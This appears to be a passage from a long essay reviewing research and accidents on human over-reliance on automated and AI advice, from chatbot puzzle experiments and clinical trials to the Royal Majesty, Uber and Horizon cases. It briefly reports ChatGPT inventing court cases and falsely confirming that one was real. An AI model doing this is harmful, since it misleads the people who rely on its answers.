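Doctors can at least judge the advice against their training. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to members of the public and volunteers from a university laboratory. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p.

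In the first experiment, 121 people solved puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short justification. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

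Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny. The 79.8% overstates how often the chatbot changed people's minds, because many would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves. The accuracy figures are more informative. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones.

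Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 14. Both figures include the many puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot. If having it available did not affect accuracy on those puzzles, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where people consulted it (14.3/0.528). They would have solved somewhat under half of these puzzles on their own, so they lost more than half of the correct answers they would otherwise have given.

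A second experiment supports that assumption, since people who used the chatbot once or never did about equally well whether it was set to be right or wrong. In the same experiment, participants who had only 30 seconds per puzzle did not consult the chatbot more often than those with unlimited time (49.9% of puzzles against 53.9%). Time pressure made Rosbach's pathologists give more weight to the AI, but their AI's figure was already on the screen, whereas these participants had to spend some of their 30 seconds typing a question.

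People who trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test resisted wrong answers more often. When Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them immediately whether each answer was correct, wrong advice had less effect but still had some.

### Does fluent language make people more credulous?

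Fluent wording probably makes a model's advice more credible, as Okumura argues. NEJM Clinician describes the results from Pakistan as evidence of a "fluency trap", but both groups in that trial read fluent advice from the same chatbot, and only the accuracy differed. The trial therefore measures the harm done by errors in fluent text, but not how much the fluency contributed. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the studies it found had directly tested the effect of fluency.

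A direct test of whether fluency makes wrong advice more misleading would give people the same wrong answer in different forms, such as a bare diagnosis, clumsy sentences and polished ones. In the mammogram experiment, a bare category on a scale was enough to mislead most of the radiologists, so advice does not have to be fluent to mislead. Their error rates cannot be compared with those of the doctors in Pakistan to see which form misleads more, because the tasks were too different.

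There is better evidence that a chatbot makes people more confident than they should be. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people working alone. Some of this increase was justified, because the chatbot raised accuracy from 45.8% to about 51%, averaged over its right and wrong answers. But confidence rose about twice as much as accuracy, and it did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

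In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked participants to rate their confidence after every puzzle. Participants were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been set to give right or wrong answers. If they had sensed a problem with the wrong answers, their ratings should have been lower. Someone who checked answers only when they felt doubt would therefore have checked the wrong ones hardly more often than the right ones.

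### People and AI together

Organisations often keep a person in charge of an AI system in the hope that the two will do better together than either would alone. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose a simple measure of whether this happens:

(accuracy together − accuracy of the better one alone) / accuracy of the better one alone

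On the dermatology questions, the doctors scored 70.8% alone and 82.6% with CORA, while CORA scored 87.5% alone. The doctors did much better with CORA than without it, but they scored slightly lower than CORA alone, by about 6% in relative terms ((82.6 − 87.5)/87.5).

Di Santi and Florida cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) as evidence that people and AI together often fail to beat the better of the two alone, and that the result depends heavily on the task and on how they work together. For example, in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of a group of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 while they diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. Yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points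 higher than the doctors without access.

Doctors have generally gained more from AI advice in newer trials. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial, doctors who used GPT-4 made better decisions about patients' care than doctors who did not, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial. Not every study has found a clear gain. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy on radiology cases was 5 percentage points higher with plain advice from a model than without it, but the uncertainty ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 12.

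In the dermatology cases, the doctors ended up with the wrong answer 67 times when CORA was right, and with the right answer 31 times when CORA was wrong. Accepting all of CORA's answers would therefore have given them 36 more correct answers, so complacency would have been the better policy if accuracy on these questions were the only aim.

According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most of the randomised trials have used written cases or similarly structured tasks. Their results therefore don't show that doctors should accept all AI advice in a clinic. A written case puts everything relevant on the page, so the doctor has no information about the patient that the model lacks. In a consulting room, a doctor may notice a limp or remember that the patient always plays down their symptoms. Di Santi and Florida point to research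 suggesting that people and AI complement each other when they have different information or make different kinds of errors. Written cases remove the benefit of having different information.

### Planted errors and net harm

Experimenters made the advice wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms, three of six diagnoses in Pakistan and about half of the puzzles. A fair objection is that current models are wrong much less often than this on many tasks. With GPT-5 as its language model, the dermatology system CORA correctly answered 93.0% of multiple-choice questions and 80.5% of open-ended questions about cases published after GPT-5's training. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. Both figures cover only the questions for which CORA rated its evidence as sufficient, and published cases are often unusual.

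The objection affects any conclusion about whether AI advice does more harm than good, because that also depends on how often the advice is wrong. The experiments still show how people respond to a wrong answer once they receive it. For two of the experiments above, the table repeats the calculation that gave a threshold of about 80% for Skitka's students and their simulated aircraft. It again assumes that people would behave the same way whatever the error rate.

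| Task | Accuracy when the advice was right (alone → with advice) | Accuracy when it was wrong (alone → with advice) | Advice helps if right more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 45.8% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 31.5% | 36% |
| Dermatology (Chanda and colleagues) | 73.4% → 89.6% | 52.2% → 33.7% | 53% |
| Simulated flying (Skitka) | 81.6% → 94.4% | 98.6% → 47.0% | 80% |

The threshold is highest for the flying task because the students rarely missed those events on their own, so the aid could prevent few errors but cause many. Shaw and Nave's puzzles were so hard that even a chatbot that was wrong half the time made people more accurate on average. The thresholds in both of the newer experiments are well below the accuracy of good models on such questions, so the evidence does not support the claim that AI advice usually makes people less accurate overall.

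When advice is highly reliable, people may lose more by ignoring it than by following it. If the chatbot were right on 95% of the puzzles and people used it exactly as they did in the experiment, they would solve about 69% of them (0.95 × 71.0 + 0.05 × 31.5). If they asked it every time and accepted every answer, they would solve 95%.

People would probably behave somewhat differently, since they tend to check a system less when it rarely fails. But someone who stops checking altogether becomes as accurate as the AI, so on average they do worse than they would alone only if the AI is less accurate than they are.

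Average accuracy can hide serious harm. Suppose a doctor who is right about 85% of patients accepts every diagnosis from a model that is right about 95%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 patients, about 14 will get a right diagnosis that the doctor would have missed (0.15 × 0.95), and about 4 will get a wrong one where the doctor would have been right (0.85 × 0.05). Patients are better off overall unless the new mistakes are, on average, more than about 3.4 times as serious as the ones the model corrects. This could happen if the model mostly corrects the names of minor rashes but occasionally misses a melanoma.

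The model's average accuracy may also not apply to the patients the doctor is treating, just as a tax program's record on domestic returns is little evidence of how well it handles foreign income. A model that is right 95% of the time overall might be right only 40% of the time on an uncommon group of patients, which is below the threshold for dermatology in the table.

Planted errors may differ from real ones in type as well as frequency. Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave the most tempting wrong answer, whereas real models make some mistakes so absurd that anyone would notice them. As with Skitka's students, frequent errors may also have made people more vigilant than they are at work.

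A trial with real patients found no sign that doctors simply copied a chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying. But the comparison would probably have missed it if the chatbot had misled doctors about one patient in a hundred, because the other 99 sets of notes would have looked normal.

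## What surveys, workplaces and accidents show

People in an experiment know that someone is watching them, and most go home the same day, so they may behave differently in their own jobs. Evidence from real jobs is harder to interpret, because nobody controls when the machine fails and its failure rate is often unknown.

### What workers say they do

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Among employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI.

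Both figures include people who answered "rarely". Counting only those who answered "sometimes" or more often, 42% relied on output without evaluating it and 31% made mistakes. About half of employees also said they engaged critically with AI most or all of the time, for example by verifying its output. These answers are compatible, since someone who checks most outputs can still rely on the rest without checking them.

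The question behind the 66% did not specify what was at stake, so the figure counts a manager who accepts a chatbot's title for a meeting along with a nurse who copies an unchecked dose into a patient's notes. Because it is sensible not to check the title, the figure does not measure how many workers are complacent.

The figure for mistakes has a different weakness, because people can report only the mistakes they noticed, and someone who never checks will notice few. Gillespie and colleagues add that people may play down conduct that looks bad, even in an anonymous survey. However, the survey did not ask how many mistakes people made before they had AI, and 58% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had improved the quality or accuracy of their work.

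In a statistical model, employees who trusted AI more engaged with it less critically, while those who knew more about AI engaged more critically. Employees with AI training were more likely than those without it to engage critically on a regular basis (53% against 40%), but also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%). Training may make people confident enough to cut corners, or it may only make them better at recognising when they have done so.

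In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of particular tasks done with AI from 319 people who used it at work at least once a week. For each example, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking and rated their confidence in the AI, in themselves and in their ability to evaluate the output. They reported critical thinking in about 60% of the examples.

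Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, roughly halved the odds that someone reported critical thinking (e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). If someone had a 60% chance of reporting it, one extra point would lower that chance to about 43%, and two extra points to about 27%. Each extra point of self-confidence raised the odds by about 30%. Lee and Moray found the same pattern among operators of their simulated pasteurisation plant three decades earlier. Participants' general trust in AI made no detectable difference once the statistical model included their confidence in it for the specific task.

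The participants' own explanations support several of the psychological theories. Eighty-three mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 58 said they had trouble checking its answers, often because they did not know the subject, and 44 said they had no time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save time and could not stop to think about the result. Someone who wrote marketing pages left the checking to another part of the team.

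None of this establishes that confidence makes people careless. A worker may be confident in an AI because it has done the same task well fifty times, and thinking less about the fifty-first result could then be good calibration. Lee and colleagues did not test whether the outputs were right. Self-reports are also better evidence of why people think they skip checks than of how often they skip them. Lee's participants sometimes confused putting less effort into a task with thinking less critically about it, and Mosier's pilots sincerely remembered checking indicators that had never lit up.

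### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records made at the time rather than anyone's memory. The records covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres who examined patients' bowels with a camera, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

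Before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were now missing about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found.

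Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to such help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Fortune* that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and that over-reliance was probably part of the cause.

The word "deskilling" in the title may be misleading even if the AI caused the decline. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill that old. The researchers make the same point when they argue that the doctors' abilities would not have drifted for other reasons. Such a quick decline looks more like doctors searching less carefully than doctors forgetting how to search. The difference matters to hospitals because people can recover their attention much faster than a lost skill.

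Something other than AI may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the doctors may have hurried because they had more work. The association remained after statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the researchers could not adjust for factors missing from their data, including how long the doctors spent looking.

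The results with the AI switched on do not fit the over-reliance theory well. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, although earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 points. If the doctors had merely come to depend on the AI, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. A change in the patients could have lowered both figures, but so could doctors no longer looking carefully even with the AI on.

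The study had no comparison group of similar centres that never installed AI. Their detection rates could have helped to settle this by showing what the suspension did by itself. There was also no sign that doctors missed more of the advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, which they found at almost the same rate in both periods. Other researchers have read the evidence on such systems more hopefully. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, calls that study's results reassuring.

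If Budzyń and colleagues are right, their finding also casts doubt on some of the evidence in favour of AI. Many trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it. In the later period at the Polish centres, the figures were 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. But if using AI had made the doctors worse at working without it, that decline would account for part of the AI's advantage.

### Three times the code

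*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses 28 months of records from a software company, covering 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. The company reached that goal ten months later, and by then it labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI.

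The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. However, the volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to every 100 changes at the start and the corresponding 310 or so at the end.

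| Human review | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

Human reviewers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, and the share of changes they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

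This is not necessarily complacency. If the AI reviewers caught the errors that people used to catch, people were right to review less, and a steady revert rate is to be expected. The rate might also have stayed steady if human reviewers had never caught many such errors.

However, developers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem with it, usually soon afterwards. Code that works but is needlessly hard to understand may cause trouble years later without anyone reverting it. He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out slower damage. Programmers also learn how their colleagues' code works partly by reviewing it. A company that reviews less of its code may end up with fewer people who can tell whether the next change is safe. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators.

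Review is also thin in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the accepted changes that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. When newcomers worked with AI, projects accepted their changes faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that the number of human comments per thousand lines of code has fallen by roughly half since early 2024. Trust in AI may not explain all of this decline, because the number also fell for changes with no detectable sign of AI. This suggests that reviewers were short of time, or that AI had written more of the code than anyone could detect. Changes with signs of AI were less likely to get a human review, typically by about 8 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the analysis stopped giving extra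 weight to the most prolific contributors.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

The software company's records describe 28 months of ordinary work. Accident reports cover only the times when something went wrong, but in much more detail. In 1997 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published a report on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Lee and See use as their example of misuse.

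The ship left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board. Within an hour, its GPS antenna cable came loose. The receiver sounded a brief alarm that none of the officers remembered hearing. It then switched to dead reckoning, which means estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind and current pushing a ship sideways. The display showed the change with the letters "DR" in small type.

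The autopilot went on steering by these estimates. Its alarm was meant to catch bad positions by comparing the GPS position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. Since both were now dead reckoning, they matched, and the alarm did not sound.

The officers on watch plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as they should have, and every hour the plotted position was where they expected. But they took the position from the same GPS receiver that was feeding the autopilot, so their check could not reveal the fault. A second receiver, which used radio signals from stations on land, was working properly, but the officers treated it as a backup in case the GPS failed and did not routinely compare the two.

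By the second evening, the ship was many miles west of its planned route. The chief officer expected to pass a buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes for Boston. When a buoy appeared on the radar at about the right time, he assumed it was that one without identifying it by eye. It was a different buoy, which marked a wreck. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then red lights high up, and finally blue and white water ahead. At about 10.25 p.m. the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles off course. Nobody was hurt.

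The fault had lasted more than 33 hours, longer than the 24 hours in Lee and See's account. If the error grew steadily, it grew by about half a mile an hour, too slowly for two successive positions on the chart to look odd. Checking the other receiver after ten hours would have shown a gap of about five miles.

The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course as causes of the accident. But it gave equal prominence to the cruise line's failure to train its officers properly in the system and to faults in the system's design. That seems fair, because the GPS had worked reliably for nearly three years, and on that voyage the most important information about it appeared as two small letters on a screen.

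### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles an hour. The job of the woman behind the wheel was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road, away from any crossing.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report, which drew on data from the car, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into the car's path.

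The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, because false alarms had been making the cars brake for no reason. It warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or soften it, although in the dark a person might not have seen Herzberg as early as the sensors did. A camera inside the car showed that the operator had spent about a third of the journey looking down, and the NTSB concluded that she was watching a television programme on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact. The sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 113 metres in that time, and an alert driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard can stop in about 60.

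Uber's managers rarely watched the recordings from inside the cars, which would have shown operators looking at their phones. The previous autumn they had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. They had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Simulations by Volvo, which made the car, suggested that this braking would probably have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

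The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's lack of adequate measures against operators' "automation complacency" among the contributing factors. In effect, it treated complacency as a known hazard of the job that the employer should have planned for. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

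### Horizon and the presumption that the computer was right

In both accidents, the people responsible for watching failed to notice a fault. In the Post Office scandal, users noticed the faults straight away, but nobody with power over those users would listen.

In 1999 and 2000, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by the company that became Fujitsu's British arm. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, used it to record sales and balance their accounts. Some soon found that Horizon showed cash shortfalls. Their contracts made them liable for losses caused by carelessness or error, and the Post Office demanded the money. Many paid out of their savings. Courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself brought most of these cases.

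Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself. In 2007 the judge in *Post Office v Castleton* decided that Horizon had been working properly and that the losses were real. The costs of the case, about £321,000, bankrupted him.

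The law made such outcomes more likely. Until 2000, anyone who relied on computer evidence in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the Law Commission's advice because it had become hard to satisfy for complex systems. Courts then presumed that a computer was working, and a defendant could rebut this only with evidence about the inside of the system.

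That evidence existed, but the sub-postmasters could not get it. They could see only a limited record of their own branch's transactions. Fujitsu kept the full transaction data and a log of known errors. Its staff could also alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office long denied this. The Post Office's investigators could ask Fujitsu for the full data but often did not. They tended to treat the shortfall as proof of theft and look no further for the missing money.

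This changed only when 555 claimants pooled their resources to sue. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that the system's original version was "not remotely robust". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, calling the prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning hundreds more.

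Complacency explains the early years of the Post Office case better than the later ones. An investigator in 2001 who assumed that a new national accounting system calculated correctly was making an ordinary mistake. But by 2013 the Post Office had written advice from one of its own lawyers that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. An organisation that goes on defending the system after such a warning is protecting itself rather than being careless.

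### Invented cases and a disputed air strike

Some lawyers have trusted chatbots too much. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a document that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Such cases are now common. A database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 worldwide by November 2025, when he was adding several a day. The effort of checking cannot explain many of them, since looking up a case takes a minute or two and a lawyer who cites a false one risks a fine and public embarrassment. The lawyer in New York said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases, so he probably thought the risk of error was close to zero. The database covers only false citations that somebody caught, and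 does not show how many lawyers use AI and check every case.

During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, an air strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, and AI's role in the strike is still disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November *Newsweek* article, describes press reports in which US officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Palantir, which makes the targeting system that American forces used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not yet say whether anyone had checked the target or what a check could have shown.

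### Is "complacency" an explanation?

In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" relabels an accident without explaining it, an objection that would apply to many accident reports. For example, an investigator might say that the officers of the *Royal Majesty* did not compare their two receivers because they were complacent. If the only evidence of their complacency is that they did not compare the receivers, the explanation is circular.

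Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that definitions of complacency tend to replace one vague term with others, such as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, instead of explaining it in terms of things that can be measured. They found the idea hard to refute because almost any failure to notice something can count as complacency. Investigators who settle on the label may also stop looking for other explanations. Finding that the alarm lasted about a second and the warning was two small letters is much more useful than finding that the officers were complacent.

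Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, defending several such concepts, including trust in automation. They argued that the concepts are based on a large body of experiments, that researchers can measure them separately from the accidents they are meant to explain, and that they lead to predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, if people in the 1993 monitoring experiment had missed just as many failures when watching was their only task, that would have been evidence against the theory that complacency comes from competing demands on attention.

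The reply works for experiments, which have a comparison group and a count of failures. It is much weaker for an accident report that infers complacency from the accident itself. The Tempe case falls in between. A camera in the car recorded where the operator was looking throughout the trip, so the NTSB did not have to infer her inattention from the pedestrian's death.

Investigators also know the outcome of the events they study. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told that a particular outcome occurred rated it as more likely than people who had not, whether or not it was the true one, an effect known as hindsight bias. The yellow light is an obvious warning to a reader who knows that the *Royal Majesty* is about to hit a shoal, but to the officer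 on watch it was one light on a dark sea, and every chart position showed the ship on course.

Hindsight is less of a problem with Horizon, because people said at the time that the system was wrong. Castleton made his 91 calls before the court case. This makes the Post Office's conduct harder to excuse than that of the ship's officers, because nobody told the officers that their GPS was broken. The closest they got to a warning came from the lookouts, late in the evening.

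Accident reports also leave out the occasions when people behaved the same way and nothing happened. Suppose ships' officers fail to compare their two receivers on 90% of all voyages. If the comparison were useless, 90% of groundings would still happen on voyages without one, and an investigator who studied only groundings might well think the omission had caused them. If the figure for groundings were 99%, skipping the comparison would multiply the risk by 11 ((0.99/0.90) ÷ (0.01/0.10)). The accident statistics for a useless check and a vital one would differ by nine percentage points, and no one could interpret that difference without knowing the figure for ordinary voyages.

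The same selection hides successes, because when an officer compares the receivers, finds a loose cable and fixes it, the ship arrives on time and no safety board writes a report. Since the 1990s, airlines have dealt with part of this problem through the Line Operations Safety Audit, which puts trained observers in the cockpit on routine flights. The observers note crews' mistakes and whether anybody catches them, and the airlines promise not to punish pilots for what the observers see. Pilots may be more careful with an observer behind them, but the notes include flights that landed safely after someone skipped a check.

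## Whether explanations and interpretable models reduce over-reliance

In most experiments, explanations have done little to help people catch a computer's errors, and some have made people more likely to accept those errors. Weizenbaum complained that people who use programs nobody understands have no reasons they can dispute, and an obvious remedy is to show them the reasons. If the tax program displayed the receipts behind each figure, the shopkeeper might notice that it had counted the same train ticket twice. Many researchers still hope for this, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may need explanations of an AI system to oversee it effectively.

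### MYCIN and the demand for reasons

MYCIN was one of the first programs that could explain its advice. Researchers at Stanford built it in the 1970s to help doctors identify and treat bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules, each with a number showing how strong the evidence was. One rule gave a strength of 0.8 to the conclusion that a round bacterium with a negative result on a standard staining test was *Neisseria*.

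*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives an example of a doctor questioning the program MYCIN. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN then displays the rule it is trying to apply. The bacterium is rod-shaped, has a negative stain and can live with or without oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, the bacterium probably belongs to a particular family. The doctor can type HOW to see where each of these facts came from. The fact about oxygen came from another rule. For the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor answered earlier.

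A doctor who had entered the wrong stain result could catch the mistake this way. The explanations also matched what the program had done, because MYCIN kept a record of the rules it used and translated them into English. But a doctor could follow a rule without being able to tell whether it was a good one. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* points out that such rules depend on deeper medical knowledge. For instance, a doctor who doesn't know that tetracycline can permanently stain growing teeth has to take the rule against giving it to young children on trust.

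*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a 1981 survey by Teach and Shortliffe, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible features of a medical advice program from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The ability to explain its decisions rated highest, with an average of 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. More than half of these doctors had signed up for a course on medical computing, so they may have been keener on computers than their colleagues.

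These ratings are reasonable if doctors expected to catch the program's mistakes themselves. However, the survey asked what would make a program acceptable to doctors, and Scott and colleagues also recommend explanations because people are more likely to accept a program that has them. Greater acceptance helps only if the program's advice is good, or if people accept the good advice and reject the rest.

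### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its actual steps from input to output. For example, a bank might give applicants two points for a steady job, subtract three for each missed payment, and lend to anyone with a positive score. A post-hoc explanation is produced separately from the process that generated the output, so it may not match that process.

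LIME is a popular method of producing post-hoc explanations. To explain why a model classified a review as positive, LIME deletes different words from the review and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple formula to the results and highlights the words with the most weight. The formula only approximates the model, and it applies only to reviews very similar to this one.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of post-hoc explanations. She reasoned that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in only 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users cannot tell which cases those are.

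Even an explanation that always predicts the model's output can give the wrong reasons for it. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Journalists approximated its scores with a formula that included race. But COMPAS might produce the same scores from age and criminal record alone, since both are correlated with race.

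Rudin also criticised explanations that highlight parts of an image. She showed a photograph of a husky with two sets of highlights, one for the evidence that it was a husky and one for the evidence that it was a flute, and the two sets looked almost the same. Such highlights show which pixels affected the output, but not how the model used them.

The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Rudin replied that this is often untrue when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as a person's age and number of previous offences. A short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. Her argument is weaker for tasks involving ordinary language, because nobody has built an interpretable model that can do what current language models do.

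Rudin's argument is mainly about whether explanations are true. It does not settle whether people who see a true explanation will notice more of a model's mistakes.

### The flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. In the first experiment, some got a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others got one that used eight features. Half of each group could see how much each feature added to the price, and the other half saw only which features the model used. Both models predicted the same price for nearly all the flats, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the experimenters presented the model.

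Seeing the formula of a two-feature model that priced flats helped people predict its prices. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. On ordinary flats, both groups would have done better to accept their model's price than to adjust it.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, as much as for 350 square feet of space, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula had the information to work this out, yet their own estimates stayed closer to the model's price than those of people who couldn't see it.

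A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again when there was no warning. The warning improved everyone's estimates, and the formula then made no clear difference.

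Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the flat. This fits the attention theory of complacency, because the extra figures on the screen, which were supposed to help with checking, gave people more to read.

The formula was very useful to the researchers, however. They could see from it that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they knew what kind of flat would expose this weakness. They had time to study the whole model, whereas the participants had to price one flat after another. This supports Rudin's view that interpretable models are easier to inspect, but to benefit from this, an organisation should have someone inspect the model before people start to use it.

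### Reasons that persuade whether or not they are good

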